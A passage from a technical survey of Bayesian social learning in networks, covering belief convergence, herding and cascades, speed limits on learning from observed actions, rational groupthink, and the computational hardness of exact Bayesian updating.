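1. A's own tosses eventually show whether h3 is true, by the argument for a single agent. If A used nothing else, its belief in h3 would tend to zero.
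2. A also uses B's reports, but these can't undo the result. An exact agent's belief is a martingale, so it converges, and its limit is the probability of h3 given everything A ever observes. A's tosses alone settle the question, so this limit is zero whatever B reports.
3. Imagine an observer with the same prior who hears A's reports and nothing else. The observer doesn't know what A has seen, but A's latest report already takes all of it into account. The observer's best estimate of the probability of h3 is therefore A's latest report, which tends to zero.
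4. B hears the same reports and has its own tosses as well. As in step 2, the additional information can't undo what the reports settle. B's belief in h3 therefore tends to zero, although B's coin gives no evidence against h3.
5. B's reports now reveal that h3 is false to anyone who hears B, and the argument repeats from listener to listener. In a strongly connected network, every agent ends up excluding each false hypothesis that any agent can exclude. By the third assumption this leaves only the truth.

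In the ring of seven agents, for example, agent 4's evidence against false hypothesis 4 reaches agent 3 first, then agent 2, and finally agent 5.

Agents come to agree because everyone's belief in the same hypothesis tends to one. The proof doesn't use Aumann's theorem or first show that neighbors agree.

Step 5 requires strong connectivity. If A couldn't hear B, directly or through others, A would remain split between h1 and h2 forever. If the list of hypotheses is finite and the prior gives each one positive probability, the result holds whichever hypothesis is true, without the exceptions in Doob's theorem.

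The shared prior matters less here than in Aumann's agreement theorem. If the agents had different full-support priors and knew each other's, they would still agree on which signal sequences have probability zero, and the steps above would lead to the same limit. With only one round of signals, however, two agents with different priors could disagree forever, even if they shared all their evidence.

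Jadbabaie and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the whole network and every other agent's likelihoods, and so can tell new evidence from repeated evidence. They remark that the result still holds if agents are uncertain about both but have prior beliefs about them. They don't prove this separately, but the steps above make it plausible. Agents would still know their own likelihoods, as step 1 requires, and a listener can understand a report that tends to zero without knowing which signals produced it.

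### Agreement among strategic agents and in other networks

In this theorem the agents report their beliefs truthfully. Real agents might have reasons not to, for example if a misleading action now would provoke a more informative response later. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus*, analyzed a broad class of games in which a player's action affects the others only through the information it reveals. Players may experiment, which means choosing an action that looks worse at the time to learn from what follows. Rosenberg and colleagues proved that players eventually lose all motives to experiment, and they gave conditions under which the players reach a consensus. In 2024 they corrected the condition for one of their results.

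Mossel and colleagues apply this work to agents who each receive one signal and whose actions reveal their beliefs. In a strongly connected network, these agents converge to a common belief even if they act strategically and care about future payoffs. If their signals are also independent given the hypothesis, that belief is the one they would reach by pooling all their signals.

Mueller-Frank (2013) considers agents who announce or choose something other than their beliefs. All agents follow the same rule, which assigns a set of best options to every state of information. The rule must be consistent, meaning that an option that is best in each of several mutually exclusive situations is also best for someone who knows only that one of them holds. Mueller-Frank proves that once learning has ended, the option each agent chooses is also a best option for its neighbors.

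When there is always exactly one best option, everyone in a connected network must end up choosing the same one. This applies to beliefs because the evidence determines a single correct probability. The result of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis therefore extends from two people to any connected network with two-way links and finitely many possible signals.

This chain can break when an agent is indifferent between options. Mueller-Frank describes three agents in a line who choose among options a, b and c. After learning has ended, the middle agent finds all three equally good and chooses b. The agent at one end keeps choosing a, which it believes has a 2/3 chance of succeeding. The agent at the other end keeps choosing c and believes option a has only a 1/3 chance. Each end agent would accept the middle agent's choice but not the choice made at the opposite end.

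The neighbor result also depends on agents knowing how the others break ties. If they know only that the others choose some best option, the result still holds when every agent hears every other agent, but it can fail in other networks.

### Knowing the truth and knowing that others know it

Agents who have all learned the truth may still be unsure what their neighbors believe, which matters when they want to act together. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study a large network in which conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and each agent receives one signal about them that is correct with probability p. Each agent then sees the signals of everyone within r links and chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action brings neither gain nor loss. The risky one brings a gain if conditions are good and all the agent's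 neighbors also take the risk, and a loss otherwise.

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, the risk is worthwhile only for an agent who is at least 75 percent sure that conditions are good and that all its neighbors will take the risk. Each neighbor must be at least as sure about conditions and its own neighbors, and so on. Rospuskova and colleagues call this state network q-belief, where q is the required probability, here 0.75. An agent has network q-belief if it assigns a probability of at least q to conditions being good and all its neighbors having network q-belief too. Network common learning occurs if, for every q below one, the probability that an agent has network q-belief under good conditions tends to one as r grows.

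Suppose the agents stand in an infinite line, p is 0.7 and r is 100, so each agent sees 201 signals. Every agent plays safe whatever signals it sees, even though in good conditions about 70 percent of them are favorable, which makes the odds of good conditions more than 10²⁹ to one.

An agent who sees 201 favorable signals could have 201 unfavorable ones just beyond its view, and the agent at the center of those would play safe. The next agent back toward the first sees all but one of the same signals. Even if conditions are good, the missing signal is unfavorable with probability 0.3, so this agent is at most 70 percent sure that its neighbor will take the risk, and it plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to each agent after that, because there is always a chance of at least 0.3 that the one unseen signal makes the neighbor play safe. After 201 steps it applies to the first agent,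 who also plays safe despite seeing only favorable signals. A larger r makes the chain longer but doesn't change the result. On the line, coordination fails whenever q is greater than p.

On a two-dimensional grid, increasing r does help. An agent's neighbor sees 2r + 1 signals that the agent doesn't, or 201 when r is 100. A single unseen signal is hard to predict, but in good conditions, between 60 and 80 percent of the 201 signals are favorable more than 99 percent of the time. Agents can therefore predict fairly well what their neighbors have seen.

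The proof for the grid must show that this confidence carries over from neighbor to neighbor. In it, agents take the risk only if favorable signals are common enough in every sizable region that some group of agents can all see. If one agent's regions pass this test, a neighbor's region can fail only when the part that the first agent can't see contains unusually few favorable signals. The probability of that falls exponentially with r, at a rate that depends on a KL divergence, while the number of regions to check is at most (2r + 1)⁴. So for large r, an agent who takes the risk can be almost certain that its neighbors will too. Network common learning occurs, and with high probability the agents take the risk when conditions are good.

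The failure on the line depends on how the agents get their evidence. Rospuskova and colleagues contrast it with a 2008 result by Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson about agents who collect private signals over time. If those signals have finitely many possible values and each agent learns the truth, the truth also becomes approximately common knowledge. When agents instead learn by seeing farther across a network, the outcome depends on the network's shape. Rospuskova and colleagues give one condition that guarantees network common learning and another that rules it out, but some networks meet neither.

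## Proofs for exact Bayesian agents who see only actions

Observers can often infer the evidence behind an agent's exact belief, but an action gives them much less information. An agent choosing between two hypotheses makes the same choice whether its belief in one of them is 0.51 or 0.99. Observers learn something new from an action only if a different private signal could have changed it.

### How a herd starts

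In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which actions stop carrying information. Agents act once each, in sequence. Each agent has one private signal and sees all earlier actions but none of the earlier signals.

Suppose agents decide whether to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent gets a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and the signals are independent given the product's quality. An agent that considers both hypotheses equally likely before seeing its own signal follows that signal.

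1. The first agent follows its signal, so its action reveals the signal.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first action, it does the same. If not, the two signals cancel out and it follows its own. Either way, its action reveals its signal too.
3. If both adopted, the third agent starts from odds of (0.7/0.3)², or a belief of 0.845 that the product is good. A favorable signal raises this to 0.927, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 0.7. It adopts in both cases.
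4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third agent's action, so it faces the same decision and also adopts. So does everyone after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third agent is in the position of the first. Agents therefore ignore their private signals once one action leads by two. Each pair of agents gets two correct signals with probability 0.49, two wrong ones with probability 0.09, and one of each with probability 0.42. The chance of a wrong herd is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5 percent. If 101 agents shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 13 times in a million.

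The chance of error depends on how agents break ties. If an undecided agent tossed a coin, the second action would be less informative, and the chance of a wrong herd would rise to 24.7 percent.

Economists distinguish a herd, in which everyone takes the same action, from an information cascade, in which the belief implied by past actions also stops changing. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) points out that a cascade implies a herd, but observers may keep learning from a herd. In the product example, a herd of adopters is a cascade, so the belief stays at 0.845. The agents know how likely the herd is to be right but cannot find out more. The herd is also fragile. Even after a million adoptions, publishing one unfavorable signal would cut the lead to one, and the next agent would follow its own signal again.

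### Signals of unlimited strength

The cascade continues because no private signal is strong enough to overrule it. In 2000, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied signals that can be strong enough to do so. Signals are unbounded if they can bring an agent's belief arbitrarily close to zero or one, as normally distributed signals can. With two hypotheses and unbounded signals, the herd is correct with probability one, as *Social learning equilibria* (2012) recounts.

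Suppose an observer sees every action but no signals. The observer's belief is a martingale, so it converges. It can't converge to a value strictly between zero and one, because a strong enough signal could still change the next agent's action. Actions would then still carry information, and the belief would keep moving. An exact Bayesian observer whose prior gives the truth a positive probability also has no chance of becoming certain of a false hypothesis. The belief in the truth therefore tends to one.

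The actions also converge. An agent that acts against the herd must have a signal that outweighs everything the observer knew, so that action moves the observer's belief across 1/2. A belief that converges to 1 can cross 1/2 only finitely many times.

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) showed in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* that learning from actions is slower than learning from signals. The difference is small for some unbounded signals but large for normally distributed ones. As the observer becomes more confident, the next agent needs a more extreme signal to disagree, and the chance of such a signal falls very quickly. The observer's log-odds so grow only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of agents. If the signals have a standard deviation of one and a mean of +1 or −1, the log-odds are on the order of 10 after a million actions, compared with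 about 2 million after a million shared signals.

*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) calls learning efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. A benevolent planner who decides what each agent hears about earlier actions can't make learning efficient unless the planner can also use payments. For a broad class of signals, a planner who could dictate how agents respond to their signals could make learning efficient.

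With more than two hypotheses, whether agents learn can depend on the prior as well as on the strength of the signals. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) gives an example with three hypotheses and two actions. Agents may need to distinguish between two hypotheses with the same best action before they can find the right action. By contrast, agents who share their beliefs and receive new signals in every period learn the truth from any full-support prior.

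### Agents who see only some of their predecessors

In 2011, Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar studied agents who each see only some of the earlier actions. Learning here means that the chance that agent n acts correctly tends to one as n grows. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) summarizes their main results. Learning requires "expanding observations", meaning that for any fixed number K, the chance that agent n sees the action of someone later than agent K tends to one as n grows. With two hypotheses, two actions and unbounded signals, this condition is also sufficient.

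The condition fails if everyone sees only the first ten agents, since no agent then has more evidence than ten actions and its own signal. It holds if each agent sees only the one immediately before it.

Agents see different actions, so they can't calculate a public belief from a common record. Acemoglu and his coauthors instead used an improvement principle, which starts from the fact that an agent can always copy a predecessor and be right at least as often. Suppose the predecessor is right 90 percent of the time, but 1 percent of agents get a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. If agents follow that signal when they get it and copy otherwise, their accuracy rises by 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.90), or 0.0009. With unbounded signals, some improvement is possible as long as accuracy is below one.

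With bounded signals, the improvements can stop before agents learn the truth. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (2015) lets each agent choose which predecessors to observe, up to a fixed number. If observing is free, learning occurs in every equilibrium when signals are unbounded and in none when they are bounded.

### One signal each, but many actions

Agents who act repeatedly can learn from each other's reactions. In *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018) studied agents who each get one signal about which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. In every period, the agents choose the hypothesis they find more probable, then see their neighbors' choices. If all links run both ways and the signals vary continuously enough to rule out ties, the chance that everyone settles on the truth tends to one as the network grows. This holds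 for connected networks of any shape, even when signals are weak and bounded.

*Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) illustrates the reason with an infinite grid where each agent sees four neighbors.

1. Agreement theorems imply that all agents settle on the same action, if they settle at all. By some late period T, any particular agent has almost certainly settled.
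2. Take two agents more than 2T links apart. No signal can have reached both by period T, so their actions are independent given the true hypothesis.
3. The two actions are nevertheless almost certain to match. Independent choices can match this reliably only if each is almost certain in advance.
4. The true hypothesis therefore practically determines the action on which agents settle. Since signals favor the truth, this must be the correct action.

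One-way links can prevent learning. In an example that Mossel and his coauthors call the royal family, five royals see one another, and each commoner sees all five royals and two neighbors in a long chain. One royal also sees one commoner, which makes the network strongly connected. Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time. With probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, all five royals start with wrong signals and make the wrong choice. Their first actions reveal five wrong signals to every commoner, who has at most three correct ones, its own and those revealed by its two neighbors' first actions. Every commoner therefore follows the royals from the second period on, and nobody learns anything more, so adding commoners doesn't reduce the risk of this failure.

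The 2015 paper also allows agents to care about future payoffs. It proves that they learn in any equilibrium if a large connected network is egalitarian, meaning that it meets two conditions for some fixed d and L:

- Each agent sees at most d others.
- If one agent sees another, information can travel back to the second agent in at most L steps.

Two-way links alone don't guarantee learning for such agents. In the "mad king" example, a king sees his court, a regent and any number of ordinary people, while the regent also sees a large bureaucracy. The people see only the king, who threatens to choose action 1 forever if any of them choose it in the first two periods. They therefore choose action 0 whatever their signals are, because they want to learn from the king's later choices, which draw first on the court's evidence and then on the bureaucracy's better evidence. Afterwards the people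 copy the king, so their own signals are never used. Agents who cared only about the present would follow their signals at the start and would learn on this network. Mossel and colleagues could not prove that the king would ever have reason to carry out his threat.

The two examples suggest that a small, widely observed group can stop a large one from learning. But in their paper on agreement, Mossel and colleagues showed that large groups with independent unbounded signals almost certainly choose correctly if everyone's preferred action becomes common knowledge, however that happens.

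Agents who think ahead may learn a lot or very little on the same network. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) constructs a range of equilibria for agents who all see each other's actions. In some they learn almost everything the group knows, and in others hardly more than they would alone. The constructions use a few "bellwethers", whose first actions determine whether the other agents later reveal their signals.

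### A limit on the speed of learning

If agents receive new signals in every period and can each learn the truth alone, no herd can mislead them forever. The remaining question is how much faster they learn by watching each other. The speed of learning is the exponential rate r at which the chance of a wrong action falls, so after t periods that chance is roughly exp(−rt).

A lone agent choosing between two hypotheses, with signals that are right with probability p, learns at speed −log(2√(p(1 − p))). With p = 0.9 this is 0.51, so the chance of error falls by about 40 percent per period. The speed is lower than the KL divergence, 1.76, because it depends on the runs in which wrong signals outnumber right ones. If n agents shared their signals, they would learn n times as fast as one.

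Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023) proved in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* that agents who see only actions can't come close to this in a large group. In any equilibrium on any strongly connected network, their speed is at most M, twice the largest log-likelihood ratio that one signal can supply. With 90 percent accurate signals, M is 2 × log 9, or about 4.4, which is less than ten times a lone agent's speed. A thousand agents therefore learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and waste at least 99 percent of their information.

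The proof supposes that agents learn faster than M and derives a contradiction.

1. An agent can copy any neighbor's last action, so in the long run it learns at least as fast as that neighbor. In a strongly connected network, all agents therefore learn at the same speed, r. Suppose r is greater than M.
2. Imagine an observer who sees the actions of one agent and its neighbors, but no signals. By copying that agent, the observer can learn at speed r too. The actions alone must therefore push the log-odds toward the truth by at least r per period in the long run.
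3. The agent's own signals can add or subtract at most M per period. The factor of two in M allows for the fact that the agent's past actions have already revealed part of what its signals showed.
4. Since r is greater than M, the evidence from actions eventually outweighs anything the agent's own signals could show. The same is true of everyone else.
5. From then on, all agents ignore their signals, so their actions reveal nothing new. But then the evidence from actions stops growing, which contradicts step 2.

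The argument also covers agents who care about the future, because they stop experimenting once they are sufficiently confident.

The theorem concerns the long run, but Huang and colleagues also calculated exact error probabilities for the first ten periods for agents arranged in a line, each seeing the neighbor on either side. By period ten, 100 signals could have influenced an agent's action. For signal accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the agents still did worse in every period than five agents sharing their signals.

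Without strong connectivity, some agents can learn much faster. If one agent sees everyone else and the others see nobody, the others' actions provide independent evidence, and the central agent learns at a speed proportional to their number. The others learn no faster than they would alone.

### Rational groupthink

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a model with two hypotheses, in which agents all see each other's actions and care only about the current period. When signals are normally distributed, a group of these agents, however large, learns more slowly than four agents who share their signals.

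Suppose everyone happens to choose the wrong action early on. An agent will dissent only if its own evidence passes a threshold. As long as nobody dissents, each agent infers that the others haven't passed it either, which counts as further evidence for the consensus. The threshold therefore rises over time, by an amount per period that tends to some q. For n agents, q solves

q = (n − 1) × λ*(q).

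If the consensus is wrong, the probability that one agent stays below the threshold shrinks exponentially at rate λ*(q). If q were too high, the others' failure to dissent would be unsurprising and therefore weak evidence, so the threshold would rise more slowly. If q were too low, their failure to dissent would be strong evidence, and the threshold would rise faster.

An agent's private evidence for the truth can therefore keep growing without ever reaching the threshold. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every agent's own signals almost certainly point strongly to the correct action, so all of them would choose correctly if they ignored the others.

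Such episodes become rarer over time, but so slowly that they limit how fast the group learns. When signals are normally distributed, a group of n agents learns at most 4n/(√n + 1)² times as fast as a lone agent. Nine agents learn at most 2.25 times as fast as one, and a hundred agents at most about 3.3 times as fast.

The effect can begin in the second period. Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups in which each member's signals become noisier, so that the group's total evidence per period stays the same. As the group grows, the probability that everyone repeats the first period's majority choice over any fixed number of later periods tends to one. That choice is right at most 84 percent of the time, however large the group.

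This proof relies on everyone seeing the same actions. The later proof by Huang and coauthors doesn't need this, and it also allows more than two hypotheses and agents who care about the future. But it requires bounded signals, whereas the groupthink result also covers normally distributed ones.

### Would other strategies help?

Brandl (2025) proved in *The Social Learning Barrier* that a limit remains even if a planner chooses everyone's strategy, so the loss is not fully explained by self-interest, which makes each agent prefer being right to being informative. For any strategies, at least one agent learns no faster than the largest KL divergence that any agent's signals provide between the two hypotheses that are hardest to distinguish. In equilibrium on a strongly connected network, all agents learn at the same speed, so the limit applies to everyone. The table gives both limits for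 two hypotheses, as multiples of a lone agent's speed.

| Signal accuracy | Lone agent's speed | Limit from Huang and colleagues | Limit from Brandl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 39.7 times | 3.97 times |
| 70% | 0.087 | 19.4 times | 3.89 times |
| 80% | 0.223 | 12.4 times | 3.73 times |
| 90% | 0.511 | 8.6 times | 3.44 times |

By the newer limit, a thousand agents with 90 percent accurate signals waste more than 99.6 percent of their information.

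The limit comes from a conflict between acting correctly and informing others. To make very few mistakes when one hypothesis is true, agents must go along with a unanimous group even if their own signals disagree. But agents that reluctant to dissent may stay unanimous forever when the other hypothesis is true. A planner can avoid this limit for half the agents by having the other half always act on their latest signal. The agents who do this never learn, but the rest can learn from them at a speed that grows with the size of the group.

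A planner can also bring everyone close to the limit in a large group with independent signals. If all agents see each other's actions, the planner can tell them to follow their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise copy the previous period's majority. Self-interested agents wouldn't keep to this plan, since each could do better by always copying the majority. Brandl notes that nobody has yet found an equilibrium in which every agent learns faster than it would alone, or proved that none exists.

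The conflict disappears if each hypothesis has two equally good actions. If each signal has two possible values, agents can then reveal their latest signal by choosing between those actions, without lowering their payoff, and the group learns as fast as if all signals were public.

### When no agent could learn alone

Both speed limits assume that every agent's own signals can distinguish every pair of hypotheses. This assumption is much stronger than global identifiability and excludes agents A and B of the running example, who need each other's evidence to identify h1. Without it, agents who see only actions may learn nothing from one another.

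Suppose an object is in the northwest, northeast, southwest or southeast, each with probability one quarter. One agent's signals eventually reveal whether it is north or south, and another's whether it is east or west. Their combined signals would identify the location, so global identifiability holds. Each agent may bet on one location or abstain. A correct bet wins 2 and a wrong one loses 3, so an agent should bet only if its belief in a location is above 0.6. The first agent's signals never favor northwest over northeast, or southwest over southeast, so its belief in any one location can't exceed one half. The same limit applies to the second agent. If they care only about the current period, both abstain forever whatever their signals, so seeing one abstain gives the other no information. Each agent is left with two locations it can't tell apart, even though each location has its own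 best action.

If each agent must instead name the location it thinks most likely, both learn the truth. Once the first agent is nearly certain that the object is in the north, it names only northern locations, and the second agent can infer the rest.

The proof for agents who share beliefs also works when they see only each other's actions, under the same assumptions. If an agent can rule out every hypothesis that differs from the truth in a particular respect, it eventually names only hypotheses that match the truth in that respect. Its listeners can then rule out the others too, and so can their listeners. In a strongly connected network, every agent eventually names the truth. The proof does not establish how fast this happens.

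*Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result for a simpler kind of agent. In each period, every agent declares one hypothesis, drawn at random according to its belief. Its neighbors use the frequency with which it has declared each hypothesis as an estimate of that belief. They combine these estimates with the evidence from their own signals by geometric averaging. In a strongly connected network with global identifiability, all agents learn the truth without seeing each other's exact beliefs or having to infer the reasons for anyone's declarations.

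## How much computation exact Bayesian reasoning takes

The convergence theorem for exact Bayesian agents describes what they would come to believe, but not how they would calculate it. The calculation is easy at first. Suppose each agent gets one signal about two equally likely hypotheses, the signals are independent given the truth, and all agents announce their beliefs in every round. In the first round, an agent's log-odds are its own log-likelihood ratio. In the second, it adds its neighbors' log-likelihood ratios, which their first announcements revealed. From the third round on, announcements also contain evidence from agents it can't hear, and the same evidence may reach it by several routes.

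*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with six agents. P hears Q and R, Q hears S and T, and R hears T and U. Suppose every signal is right 70 percent of the time, so a favorable one adds 0.85 to the log-odds and an unfavorable one subtracts 0.85. Q's second announcement reveals the sum of the evidence from Q, S and T. P knows Q's own share from the first announcement, so it can subtract that to get the sum for S and T. It can get the sum for T and U from R in the same way. But P needs the sum for S, T and U, and adding the two sums counts T twice.

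If S and T had favorable signals and U an unfavorable one, the three signals together are worth one favorable signal, or a belief of 0.7. Adding the two sums would count T's signal twice and give 0.845. P can avoid this mistake here because only one combination of signals fits both sums. If both sums are zero, however, T may have had the only favorable signal of the three or the only unfavorable one, and P has to weigh the two possibilities.

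Economists call the failure to correct for shared sources redundancy neglect. A related mistake, "data incest", occurs when agents overlook their own influence on what they hear, like the careless agent who counted its own coin toss twice after hearing it back from B.

### Searching through the possible signals

Hązła and colleagues describe a general method for calculating exact beliefs. It uses signal profiles, each of which assigns one possible signal to every agent.

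1. The agent lists every profile that is consistent with its own signal.
2. For each profile, it works out what all the other agents would have heard and announced if that profile were the true one.
3. After each round, it deletes the profiles under which a neighbor would have announced something else.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the remaining profiles under each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule.

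In the example, P starts with 32 profiles. The first announcements reveal Q's and R's signals, which leaves 8 profiles, and the second announcements leave one or two.

The second step takes most of the computation. To predict what Q would announce under one profile, P must know which profiles Q would still consider possible, and that depends on what Q would have heard from others. P therefore needs a separate list of profiles for every other agent under every profile. With n agents and two possible signals each, the bound on the running time contains the factor 2²ⁿ⁻¹, so each additional agent makes the search roughly four times as long. For 30 agents, this factor is about 6 × 10¹⁷. The memory required also grows exponentially. If new signals arrived in every period, the profiles would also get longer over time.

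### Why no fast method is likely to exist

Hązła and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Fast" and "quickly" here mean in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The vast majority of computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

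The proof concerns agents who announce only which hypothesis they find more probable, and the network of six agents is enough to show its main idea. If Q and R had favorable signals and still favor the hypothesis in the second round, P learns that at least one of S and T had a favorable signal, because Q would have changed its mind only if both had unfavorable ones. P learns the same about T and U from R. If S, T and U are drawn as points, with one line from S to T and another from T to U, the agents with favorable signals must include at least one end of every line. Such a set of points is called a vertex cover. Five of the eight possible combinations of signals for S, T and U meet this condition, and P has to weigh all five.

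Finding the size of a graph's smallest vertex cover is hard when the graph has many points. It is NP-hard even to distinguish graphs of n points that have a cover of at most 0.85n points from graphs in which every cover has at least 0.999n points. Hązła and colleagues turn any such graph into a network of agents.

1. Each point becomes an agent that receives the signal 1 with probability 0.4 if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.3 if hypothesis 0 is true. Otherwise it receives the signal 0. It announces the hypothesis that matches its signal.
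2. Each line becomes an agent that has no evidence of its own and hears the agents at its two ends. A 1 and a 0 together slightly favor hypothesis 1, since 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The line agent therefore announces 1 unless both ends announced 0.
3. A deciding agent hears all the line agents announce 1. It concludes that the points with signal 1 form a vertex cover, but it doesn't know which one.
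4. If every cover has at least 0.999n points, at least 0.999n of the signals were 1.
5. If there is a cover of at most 0.85n points, almost certainly no more than 0.998n of the signals were 1. Under hypothesis 1, the probability of getting exactly that small cover is at least 0.42ⁿ, while all sets of more than 0.998n points have a combined probability of at most 0.41ⁿ. A similar comparison holds under hypothesis 0.
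6. The deciding agent also hears one further agent, whose evidence for hypothesis 0 is strong enough to outweigh 0.998n signals of 1 but not 0.999n.

As n grows, the deciding agent's correct belief in hypothesis 1 therefore tends to one if all covers are large and to zero if a small one exists. An agent that could calculate this belief even roughly could tell the two kinds of graphs apart. The calculation is thus hard even when the correct belief is so far from one half that a small error would not move it to the other side.

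Hązła and colleagues prove the same kind of hardness when agents announce their exact beliefs. Their proof uses a different problem, which is to decide whether some of the sets in a given collection together contain every element exactly once.

A later paper by the same four researchers, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), strengthens the result for agents who announce only their preferred hypothesis. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much harder problems. One of these is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other to make it false.

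The 2018 paper turns each such game into a network where one agent should be almost certain of one hypothesis if the first player can force a win, and almost certain of the other if not. The proof builds the network in stages. Once one agent's belief depends on the solution to a hard problem, another agent who hears that belief can face a harder problem. The construction needs at most fifty different signal distributions. The proof doesn't extend to agents who announce beliefs with unlimited precision. For them, the paper shows that calculating the exact belief is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, but it doesn't show that approximating the belief is equally hard.

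These worst-case results make it unlikely that any method is fast for every network and every set of announcements, but a method could still be fast for most of them. In the vertex-cover proof, the announcements that the deciding agent hears have an exponentially small probability. The construction also guarantees log-odds of only about 0.00022n, so near-certainty requires tens of thousands of points. Hązła and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard when the difficult signals have a non-negligible chance of occurring.

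Choosing the order in which agents act can be hard too. *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard* (Úradník, Wang and Gao, 2025) considers agents who act once each and see only their neighbors' earlier actions. Finding the order that maximizes the expected number of correct actions is NP-hard, and so is approximating that maximum closely. Both results hold even if the agents use the simpler rule of following the majority of what they see.

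### Networks and signals that make it easier

Exact reasoning takes much less computation in a transitive network, where each agent directly hears everyone its neighbors hear. The six-agent network would be transitive if P also heard S, T and U. P would then hear everything Q hears, so it could predict what Q would announce after each signal Q might have received. P would only need to list each agent's possible signals separately, rather than every combination of them. For 30 agents with two hypotheses, two signals and two actions, the bound on the running time falls from about 2 × 10²¹ steps to about 14,000, ignoring constant factors. Larger networks also remain manageable if the number of agents who can influence any one agent, directly or through others, stays below a fixed limit.

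*A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017) gives a weaker condition for agents who announce exact beliefs and receive new signals every period. If evidence from one agent can reach another by two paths that share no intermediate agent, the second agent must also hear the first directly. The six-agent network fails this condition because T's evidence reaches P through both Q and R, but P does not hear T directly. If it did, P could add the two sums and subtract T's share once.

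Under this condition, an exact agent's log-odds are a weighted sum of its own past log-odds and those it has heard from other agents, plus the evidence from its newest signal. The weights depend only on the network, so agents who know the network's structure can calculate them in advance. Some weights on older beliefs are negative, to cancel evidence that would otherwise count twice.

For example, two agents, A and B, hear each other and both start with even odds. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the log-likelihood ratios of A's signals in the first three periods, and y1, y2 and y3 those of B's signals.

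| Period | A's log-odds | B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | y1 |
| 2 | x1 + x2 + y1 | y1 + y2 + x1 |
| 3 | x1 + x2 + x3 + y1 + y2 | y1 + y2 + y3 + x1 + x2 |

To get its period-3 log-odds, A adds both agents' period-2 log-odds, which counts x1 and y1 twice. It then subtracts both agents' period-1 log-odds to remove the duplicates, and adds x3. In period 4, the weights on the log-odds from periods 3, 2 and 1 are 1, −1 and 1. A higher report in an earlier period can therefore lower a listener's belief, although a higher report in the latest period always raises it.

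Normally distributed signals make the calculation manageable on any network. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, study agents who each measure an unknown number once, with normally distributed errors of equal size, and then repeatedly tell each other their best estimates. Each estimate is a weighted average of the measurements. An agent can find the right weights by inverting a matrix with at most one row per agent, without searching through possible measurements. For example, if agent P knows only the sum of S's and T's measurements and the sum of T's and U's, its best estimate is a quarter of the two sums' total. This estimate is as precise as the average of 2⅔ independent measurements. An agent that overlooked that both sums include T's measurement would think the estimate was as precise as the average of four.

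If all links run both ways, the agents' estimates converge to the plain average of all the measurements in at most 2ND rounds, where N is the number of agents and D is the largest number of links separating any two of them. The calculation assumes that agents can do arithmetic with unlimited precision.

### Few messages, but difficult calculations

Even when beliefs are hard to calculate, agents may not need to exchange many of them. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) considers two exact Bayesian agents who share a prior and take turns announcing their beliefs. With probability at least 1 − δ, they agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) messages, no matter how much each of them knows. For example, 64 messages are enough for them to agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75.

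The proof tracks the average squared belief over everything the agents initially consider possible. When Ann announces her belief, Bob updates his own using both her announcement and his evidence. The average square of his new belief exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between the two. If the two beliefs still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by at least δε². The average square can't exceed one, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

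This is consistent with the examples in which two people repeat the same conflicting beliefs for an arbitrarily long time, because it requires only that long standoffs over a large difference be improbable under the shared prior. Aaronson also shows that two-bit messages are enough, with a bound larger only by a constant factor. In a strongly connected network of N agents, the number of messages is at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another.

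Aaronson also considers how much computation the agents need to calculate the messages. In his procedure, the two agents add random noise to their announcements, which makes estimates based on random samples almost indistinguishable from exact ones. They must be able to sample what each of them might know before the conversation. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the example with 64 messages, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 262,144, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

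The hardness theorems are compatible with this result. Aaronson's calculation covers only two agents and allows a small probability of failure, while the hardness proofs use larger networks and extremely improbable announcements.

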